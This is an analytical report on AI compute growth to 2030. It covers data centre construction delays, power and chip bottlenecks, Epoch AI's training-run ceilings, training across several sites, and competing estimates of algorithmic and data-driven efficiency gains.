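In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle wanted to be able to delay its payments if the site missed its 2028 target, not to leave the deal. Oracle says the project is on schedule, and Blue Owl, whose subsidiary is building the campus, says the notice doesn't change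 the financial commitments.

The notice is therefore evidence that the project could be delayed, but it doesn't prove that it will be. A pipeline finished in February 2027 would still be ready well before the target. But Oracle had negative free cash flow of $5 billion in its latest quarter, so it has more reason than richer hyperscalers to avoid paying for a building it can't use. If tenants generally make developers bear this risk, developers may find it harder to borrow for sites that don't yet have every permit.

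### What "half of planned capacity" means

The Week reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50% of planned data centre capacity may "come to fruition in the near term". The estimate almost certainly comes from the bank's May 2026 research, which covers only US capacity and forecasts how much of it will open on schedule. The share is about 60% for capacity due in the next year and about 50% for capacity due over the next two years, compared with a historical 72% for projects due within a year. The other half includes projects that open late as well as those that are cancelled.

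Delays slow compute growth for long only if they keep getting worse, whereas cancelled capacity never arrives. Suppose scheduled capacity doubles every year, 72% opens on time and the rest opens a year late. Each year's openings then equal 86% of that year's schedule, because the previous year's late projects add 14%, and openings still double every year. If the on-time share drops to 60%, openings fall to 74% of the schedule and growth slows to 1.7x that year. If the share then stays at 60%, growth rebounds to 2.2x the following year as the larger group of late projects opens.

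Goldman Sachs still expects very rapid growth. US data centres added 8.5 GW in 2025, and the bank puts additions at 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. It calls these additions "scheduled", but its forecast of 95 GW of total capacity at the end of 2027 seems to include them in full, so it has probably already discounted them for delays.

The 2027 figure looks optimistic. In August 2026, CNN reported a JPMorgan estimate that builders had not started on about 60% of the capacity due in 2027. Construction usually takes 18 to 24 months, so a project started that month would open in 2028. Goldman Sachs thinks heavy spending could shorten construction to as little as a year, which would just barely allow some of these projects to open in 2027.

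Reports have also overstated other estimates of delay. Sightline Climate, a data company, expected 30% to 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). The study covered at least 16 GW of planned capacity worldwide, only 5 GW of which was under construction. The headline of TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* makes the forecast sound like a count of US projects already cancelled or delayed. Sightline had found that 26% of projects were late in 2025, so it did expect delays to become more common.

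Satellite images provide a more direct check. The analytics company SynMax looks for cleared land and new foundations, then compares the images with permits, company statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center construction sites* describes the results, which the companies building the data centers dispute. Satellite images show outdoor work well but can't show whether the transformers have arrived.

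### Do longer lead times slow compute growth?

Delays at individual sites don't by themselves make compute grow more slowly, but there is an argument that larger projects will. Second and Ho (2025), in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, define lead time as the time between planning a project and using the result. They estimate that it grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute:

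| What the laboratory has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million–$1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

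Investors could offset longer lead times by starting earlier, but nobody knows what a much larger investment in AI would earn. Second and Ho therefore expect investors to fund one step, wait for the returns and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer than the last, so investors also wait longer for the evidence that would justify another. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Second and Ho think longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

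A simple model gives a similar delay and shows where it comes from. Let compute grow in steps of 2.2x, which would each take one year if lead times stayed the same. At one extra year per tenfold increase, each step adds 0.34 years to the lead time. The table shows the years needed to reach each level, starting from $15 billion:

| Value of compute | Constant lead times | Longer lead times, steps overlap | Longer lead times, each step waits for the last |
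|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| $73 billion | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| $160 billion | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| $351 billion | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| $773 billion | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

Most of the five-year delay comes from investors waiting for each step to pay off before approving the next. If they approved a new step every year instead, the delay would be less than two years. The result also depends on how quickly lead times grow. Epoch AI considers it plausible that they grow by only four months per tenfold increase, in which case the last column would also end at 6.7 years.

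However, builders can start many projects at once. Ten 1 GW sites need not take longer than one, so lead time should depend on the size of each project, not on the total investment. Epoch AI partly accepts this argument, noting that builders divide very large data centres into phases and can apply for permits before they have funding. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building, which few others can do at that scale. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, was expected to take four to five years.

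Investors have so far been less cautious than the argument assumes. The hyperscalers tripled their investment in two years without waiting for clear returns. Lenders do release money in stages, but the stages can be short. In one deal that Broadcom partly guarantees, Epoch AI expects about 16 payments over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. The lenders are waiting for equipment they could seize after a default, not for proof that AI is profitable.

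Building data centres in parallel works less well when every site needs the same scarce inputs. Ten projects started together compete for the same electricians and transformers, and most depend on the same few chip factories. Investors also have to commit to all ten before the first has earned anything. If they lose confidence, the lead-time argument will become stronger, because they would wait for results from each round before paying for the next.

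## How large a training run the limits allow by 2030

A finished chip adds nothing to usable compute until it has a building and a power supply. The compute a company can use is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

usable compute = min(chips delivered, chips the power can run, chips the buildings can hold)

Suppose a company has 10 million H100-equivalents, power for 13 million and buildings for 12 million, and doubles these inputs one at a time:

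| Million H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Buildings | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Chips double | 20 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Buildings double too | 20 | 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Power doubles too | 20 | 26 | 24 | 20 |

Doubling the chips increases usable compute by only 20%, because the company then runs out of buildings. Doubling the buildings as well adds another 8% before the company runs out of power.

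National totals can hide a shortage because chips and power have to be in the same place. If one site has 6 million chips but power for only 4 million, and another has 4 million chips and power for 6 million, there is enough power in total for all 10 million chips, but only 8 million can run. One company can also be short of chips while another is short of power.

### Too few chips or too few buildings?

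Reports in 2026 seemed to contradict each other about which input was scarcest. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre factories with chip designers' demand for wafers. In its model, AI takes just under 60% of that output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC could not fully meet demand for two years because it first had to build more cleanroom space. Redirecting a quarter of the wafers meant for smartphones would yield only about 0.7 million more Rubin chips, which would still need memory. By May, according to Hindustan Times, Chiam was saying there weren't enough chips to fill the data centres under construction.

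In October, Morgan Stanley's analysts warned that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). They expected US data centres to have about a third less power through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) puts Morgan Stanley's shortfall at 32 GW. If both figures describe the same gap, the chips would need about 96 GW and data centres would have about 64 GW.

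SemiAnalysis compared chip output in 2026 and 2027 with orders, while Morgan Stanley compared its forecast of chip sales with the power it expected through 2028. Both could be right if chips are scarce now and power becomes scarcer later.

Direct evidence also shows that some chips are already idle for lack of power. Internal Amazon emails seen by Business Insider show that the company expected $5 billion of Nvidia racks to arrive in August 2026, and about $3 billion a month after that, before some of the sites were ready. Amazon stored some of the racks in warehouses because certain sites had no power for them. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out that the emails don't show that all the new equipment is idle. Even if all of it were, deliveries from August to December would total $17 billion, or 8% of Amazon's planned capital spending for the year.

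Larger estimates of idle hardware are less convincing. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, thinks $200–300 billion of chips may be in storage or without power. At the B200's price per unit of compute, that would be 14 to 21 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. If so much were idle, customers would probably not pay SpaceX very high rents for compute. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* reports that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in use, but that figure probably includes unfinished data centres.

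In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was already complaining of chips he couldn't plug in. "I don't have warm shells to plug into", he said, as quoted by Tunguz in *What if we run out of capacity*. (A warm shell is a building with power and cooling in place.) For the industry as a whole, chips still seemed to be the scarcer input in late 2026, because memory makers were rationing customers. The constraint therefore didn't simply move from chips to buildings during 2026.

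The chip shortage may even explain some of the stored racks, because buyers who fear missing out on chips have good reason to take them early, even without a place to put them. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only on delivery to a data centre, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026).

### Epoch AI's four ceilings

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four limits would allow by 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, a step similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

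| Limit | Supply available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI estimated how much power a single training run could get in 2030 by assuming that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get about 8 GW, which is more than the 6 GW or so needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

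The chip estimate assumed production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and HBM, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster. It then subtracted chips that other companies would own or that would be serving customers. The median estimate left 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The smaller run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 20 million.

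The data ceiling follows from two rules given earlier. With 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so C ≈ 6ND becomes

C ≈ 0.3 × D²

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. That would support a training run of about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI filled the gap mainly with images and video, which it thought could add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens. This is the weakest part of the study because nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from video. The estimate also depends on how many tokens an image is worth. Epoch AI considered values from 2 to 290.

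The study left out synthetic data, which models generate. Epoch AI thought using it might remove the data limit but would roughly double the compute needed for a given result. In its later report *AI in 2030*, it was more confident that the data limit can be overcome, because developers now train models to reason by having them work through problems, which uses a lot of compute but little new human text.

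The latency limit comes from steps that can't run in parallel. Developers divide the training text into batches, and the model's parameters change after each one, so each batch must finish before the next starts. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. Epoch AI estimated that on a very large cluster this takes at least about 400 microseconds per layer, however many chips there are.

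With 60 million tokens per batch, the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP has about 13.7 million batches. If the model has 600 layers (an illustrative number), the minimum time is

13.7 million × 600 × 0.0004 seconds ≈ 38 days

That fits easily into a run of several months. But larger models have more layers and need more batches, so a run 20 times as large would take at least 280 days. Developers could use larger batches, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves the model little more than a smaller one would.

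Power and chips were the tightest limits overall, and training runs would likely reach the power limit first. Epoch AI's overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is lower than its median for chips alone because a run has to stay within every limit at once, and each limit might turn out lower than expected.

### How the forecast has held up

Sales of compute have grown about 2.5x since 2024, within the range of 1.9x to 2.9x a year implied by Epoch AI's assumptions. Even if sales after 2026 stayed at the 33 million H100-equivalents a year in the earlier illustration, the world's stock would reach about 187 million by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's study assumed that one run could get 26% of the stock, or 48 million, which is more than twice what a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs.

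Data centre capacity is growing faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024. Goldman Sachs forecasts that US data centres will pass 90 GW in 2027, three years earlier than Epoch AI expected, though that forecast looks optimistic. Even Morgan Stanley's warning implies that about 64 GW will be available for new chips through 2028, more than twice the 30 GW that Epoch AI had allowed for all US AI in 2030. The power shortage of 2026 is relative to what companies now want to build, which is far more than Epoch AI expected.

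Bernstein analysts consider only about 35% of the planned US capacity credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. But supply could fall well short of the plans and still exceed the 2024 forecast.

The largest known training run in 2025 was also larger than projected. At 4x a year, the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 2024 would have grown to 2 × 10²⁶ in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4. From there, the largest run has to grow about 3.3x a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

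It is unclear whether training compute is still growing that fast. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and there appears to be no published estimate for the closed frontier models released in 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, made a bolder forecast. Extending existing trends, it projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If the 2025 model is Grok 4, that comes to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI expected the world's installed AI compute to grow only 2.3x a year, but argued that training runs could grow faster because each used only about 2.5% of the installed compute while running.

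That leaves less room than it seems. If training compute grows 4x a year and the stock grows 2.3x, a run's share after five years is

2.5% × (4 ÷ 2.3)⁵ ≈ 40%

The forecast of 1,000x would require one company to use two-fifths of the world's AI compute for a single run. If training compute grew 5x a year, the upper end of the report's historical trend, the run would need more than the world's entire stock. Longer runs or faster growth in the stock would reduce the share. If the stock grew at the 2.5x a year recently seen in sales, the 1,000x run would need 26%, the same share as in the 2024 study. The forecast is possible, but it depends on one company having an unusually large part of the world's chips.

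### The largest single sites

According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3x a year, since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. By July 2026, the record was held by a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 700,000. Earlier growth was slower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5x a year.

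New Carlisle was still the largest site by power in November, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and in August Epoch AI projected that it would grow to 1.5 GW and 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Using all of that capacity for 100 days at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, one run would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 25 times the compute of Grok 4. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take more than four years.

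The largest single site had 700,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If that record kept doubling every seven months, in 2029 one site would have the 20 million needed for that run. If it doubled every nine months, this would happen in early 2030. Such a site would need about 5 to 7 GW for its computing equipment, assuming chips become 33% to 52% more energy-efficient each year for three years after Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected the largest sites of 2030 to have 1 to 5 GW, so power may prevent the trend from lasting.

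A large site also may not be a single training cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings (usually within 10 km) with the same owner or operator as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them.

### Training across several sites

A developer who can't get enough power at one site can split a training run across several. Each site keeps a copy of the model, processes part of every batch, and calculates how each parameter should change. The sites then exchange and average these changes before starting the next batch. The training text can stay where it is, but every exchange involves one number for each parameter.

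The time per exchange depends on the size of the model and the capacity of the links:

time per exchange = 2 × N × 8 ÷ F + delay

N is the number of parameters, each change takes 8 bits, and F is the number of bits a link can carry per second. The factor of 2 is there because the sites first combine their changes and then send the result back round the network. The delay is the time signals take to travel, which Epoch AI put at 0.11 seconds per exchange for sites on an 11,000 km loop of fibre around the United States.

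The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have about 41 trillion parameters and need 13.7 million exchanges. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030. A single large network switch in 2024 could handle 51.2 terabits per second, about one-eightieth of the lower figure.

| Capacity of each link | Time per exchange | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 51.2 terabits per second | 12.9 seconds | 5.6 years |
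| 4 petabits per second | 0.27 seconds | 43 days |
| 20 petabits per second | 0.14 seconds | 23 days |

These totals assume that the chips stop calculating during each exchange, but developers can overlap some of the communication with calculation. However, every site has to wait for the slowest one, so a fault at one site can delay all the others.

The faster links would need many switches and fibres between each pair of sites, but Epoch AI thought they would cost little compared with the chips. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, so the method works at smaller scale, though the distance between those centres isn't clear. These network estimates date from 2024, and later equipment may perform better.

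Spreading a training run across several sites raised Epoch AI's upper limit on power from 5 GW to 45 GW. A developer can use spare capacity on several regional grids instead of waiting years for a new transmission line to one site. For a run that needs 6 GW, three 2 GW sites would be much easier to find than one 6 GW site. Using several sites doesn't increase the total supply of electricity, turbines or transformers, and it helps little if the developer needs its other sites to serve customers.

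### What companies will pay for

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated how large a training run would be technically possible by 2030, but left open whether anyone would pay for it. It projected that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and *AI in 2030* put the cost at about $200 billion.

Current prices imply a similar amount. Epoch AI estimates that the expanded Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. If compute per dollar keeps growing at its historical rate of 30% a year, the price would fall to about $11,000 in 2030, and 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $220 billion. If the cluster lasted five years, a five-month run would use one-twelfth of its life and account for about $18 billion of its cost, roughly a third of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

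A large laboratory could therefore afford the run if someone else financed the cluster, but such financing has become harder to get. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or use savings. By the autumn, borrowing costs had risen and several data centre companies had postponed share sales. According to 卜, Nvidia is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to help one developer build. The guarantee suggests that lenders wanted more security than OpenAI could offer.

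Companies may also choose to use their compute for other things. The power ceiling assumes that a company puts 80% of its AI capacity into one run, but final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If the company with the most AI capacity in 2030 gave 8% of it to its largest run, that run would get about 0.8 GW and reach roughly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would still be more than 50 times the compute of Grok 4, but the compute used in the largest run would have grown only about 2.2x a year since 2025.

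## How much algorithmic progress contributes and whether it depends on scale

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows only about 2.2x a year, progress will depend more on how fast developers improve their methods. Estimates of that rate range from 1.6x to 60x a year. These estimates rest on poor data, and researchers have used "algorithmic progress" to mean several different quantities.

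### How researchers infer efficiency

When a lab trains a better model than last year's, it has usually changed both its method and its compute. To measure how much the method contributed, researchers compare how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same result.

The direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to run old and new methods side by side. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, rebuilding 15 models and finding a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the target. New methods look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old method can reach it with a bit more compute. They seem to account for almost all the progress when the target is hard, because the old method might never reach it with any practical amount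 of compute.

Researchers can also collect the results of many published models and fit an equation to them. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 2.8x a year given earlier, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well models predicted two standard collections of text. It started from the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of parameters, N, with an "effective" number that grows with the date:

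effective N = N × exp(a × years since the reference year)

If the growth rate a is 0.5, a model built two years after the reference year counts as 2.7 times its real size. The number of training tokens is adjusted in the same way, and the fit finds the growth rates that best match the results. The required compute halved every 5 to 14 months (95% interval), which is an efficiency gain of 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Over the whole period, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient while compute grew about 10 million-fold, so compute accounts for 62% of the combined gain on a log scale.

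The equation wrongly assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Parker Whitfill, who raised this problem, argued that correcting for it could cut the estimated gain to about a tenth. Anson Ho, the study's first author, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

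### Progress at the frontier

Predicting text is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmarks instead, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Good models soon reach nearly full marks on any one benchmark, so they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

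Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the capability of the best available model has risen by about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version with newer data as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

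They then split the credit between compute and methods:

capability = k × ln F + b

Comparing models that share a training recipe and differ only in size gives an average return to extra compute of 0.168. Among frontier models, the quality of the method rose 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. With no growth in compute, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 a year, a little over half the actual rate.

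The value of k comes from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models give an efficiency gain of 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 models give 20x. Including the statistical error for each generation, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

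### Catching up

Frontier progress is a rise in the best capability any model has reached. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that catch-up progress ran at 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit.)

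MIRI starts with a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Among models that reach that score, it selects each one that used less training compute than any earlier one, then fits a line through their compute and release dates. The slope gives the rate of catch-up at that score. MIRI then repeats the procedure for higher scores.

The median rate is 16x. The 60x is an average with weights chosen by judgement, and the fitted rate at one score, 45 points, raises it a lot. That rate is almost 30,000x a year because the line starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Methods can't have improved that much in a week. Without that score, the same weights give about 25x. MIRI's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

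A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its method unreliable because the results vary so widely. But the critic's forecast was close to MIRI's. The critic expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model, to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, and MIRI expected it to fall 20-fold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
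|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute needed to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8–5.3x |
| Ho and colleagues | Quality of methods in frontier models, from benchmarks | 6x | 1–50x |
| MIRI | Compute needed to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–200x |

These rates can all be right because they measure different things. The lowest covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out everything developers do to the model afterwards. The highest compares an expensive first model with the cheaper models that followed it.

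The catch-up rate also doesn't include the cost of running the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, outperformed the older model with about a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and generated far more tokens per answer.

Even similar estimates of algorithmic progress may not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3x to 4x a year. One comes from the study of text prediction, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the prices companies charge for AI output.

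### Where the gains came from

A forecast depends on both the source and speed of past algorithmic gains. If they came from a steady flow of inventions, they could continue even if compute stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates the source of the 22,000-fold gain by reconstructing it from individual improvements.

The study started with a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, to measure how much more compute the model needed. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than 2x. Together they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Multiplying the 7.9x by other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts (2x),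 better data (3x) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6x) brings the total to 76x, which is 290 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

The next experiment tested whether savings grow with scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, separately for each design. They then subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part no model can remove. What remained fell as a power of compute, with these exponents:

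| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with components from about 2017 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The two transformers have similar scaling exponents, so the components added since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. But transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

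The exponents also say how fast the saving grows. If the new design's exponent is p and the old one's is q, the saving is proportional to

C^(p/q − 1)

For the 2017 transformer, p/q − 1 is about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies its saving over the LSTM by about 2.1. According to Epoch AI's review, the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, whereas the paper takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023. The paper's estimate at that scale therefore assumes that the saving grows by another factor of about 20 beyond the range the researchers tested.

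With that extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to transformers saves 352x at 2023 scale. Switching from the 2020 scaling law to the Chinchilla rule saves another 3.7x, and everything else saves 2.6x. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The 88% mentioned earlier is the share of this total, on a log scale, that comes from the two switches:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log 3,360 ≈ 88%

As a share of the full 22,000x, they would account for 72%.

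The result is suggestive, but the exact figures are uncertain. The final experiments were small, taking three days on eight old Nvidia V100 chips. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, although the two switches would still account for most of it. The 3.7x comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and assumes that developers followed the 2020 law before Chinchilla, though for many models nobody knows whether they did.

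Scale may matter even more than the paper found. The paper treated mixture of experts as a constant 2x compute saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a 7x saving at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute.

Forethought, a research organisation, also used figures from an earlier version of the paper to separate the two kinds of progress. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, but only about every 13 months for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from adopting the transformer.

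### A method that saves more in larger runs

Suppose a new method saves 2x in a training run of 10²¹ FLOP and 20x in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, with the saving growing smoothly in between:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Saving | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.0x | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| 10²² | 3.6x | 3.6 × 10²² |
| 10²³ | 6.3x | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁴ | 11x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁵ | 20x | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |

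If a small laboratory at the top of the table and a large one at the bottom both adopt the method, both gain effective compute, but the large one's lead grows. It had 10,000 times as much compute as the small one, and it now has 100,000 times as much effective compute.

Measuring efficiency against the old method also counts gains that didn't come from new ideas. If compute grows 4x a year, measured efficiency grows 1.41x a year, even if nobody invents anything after the first year. If compute growth drops to 2x a year, measured efficiency grows 1.19x a year, and effective compute grows 2.4x a year instead of 5.7x.

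The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, because the paper assumes that mixture of experts always saves 2x.

A laboratory that can run only small experiments might also reject a method like the one in the table, because a 2x saving is easy to miss if the old method has had years of careful tuning. But some methods that look good in small runs save less in large ones.

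### Does cheap imitation show efficient discovery?

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that abilities first seen at the frontier reach open-weight models small enough for a personal computer in less than a year. This does not show that a laboratory with little compute could have discovered those abilities itself.

But a follower already knows that the goal is reachable, and may be able to read how others reached it. It can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the language model BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, an apparent saving of about 33x. A developer who had to train BERT first would have used 103% of BERT's training compute. If ten small models shared one BERT, each would account for 13%, a saving of less than 8x.

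Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but doesn't give a developer who has only trained models up to a certain size access to higher capabilities. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate and still found gains of 6x a year, so distillation probably doesn't explain all the progress, though developers often don't disclose whether they used it.

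MIRI deliberately included distilled models, reasoning that existing models will normally help to train later ones. That choice makes sense for predicting how soon others can match a capability, but it is much less useful for estimating how much compute the first laboratory needed.

### Gains from better data

Much of what looks like better algorithms may be better data. If methods became 10x more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions. Llama 2 may well still be better at predicting obscure forum posts and spam, which few people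 want a model to do.

A measure based on predicting ordinary web text could miss most of the benefit of better data. The forum comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* makes this objection to the LSTM experiments. Benchmark scores may instead overstate the improvement in ordinary use, because developers can choose training data that resembles the tests.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of data and training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

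The combined gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, much less than the 44x you get by multiplying these figures. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because their separate effects explain most of the variation in test scores, but their compute savings seem to overlap heavily.

The balance may be different in large runs. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can absorb more, and filtering leaves less text to train on. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Also, most of the collections Patel and Han used were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a model only so many times by choosing better pages from it. The experiment didn't cover synthetic data or data written by paid experts.

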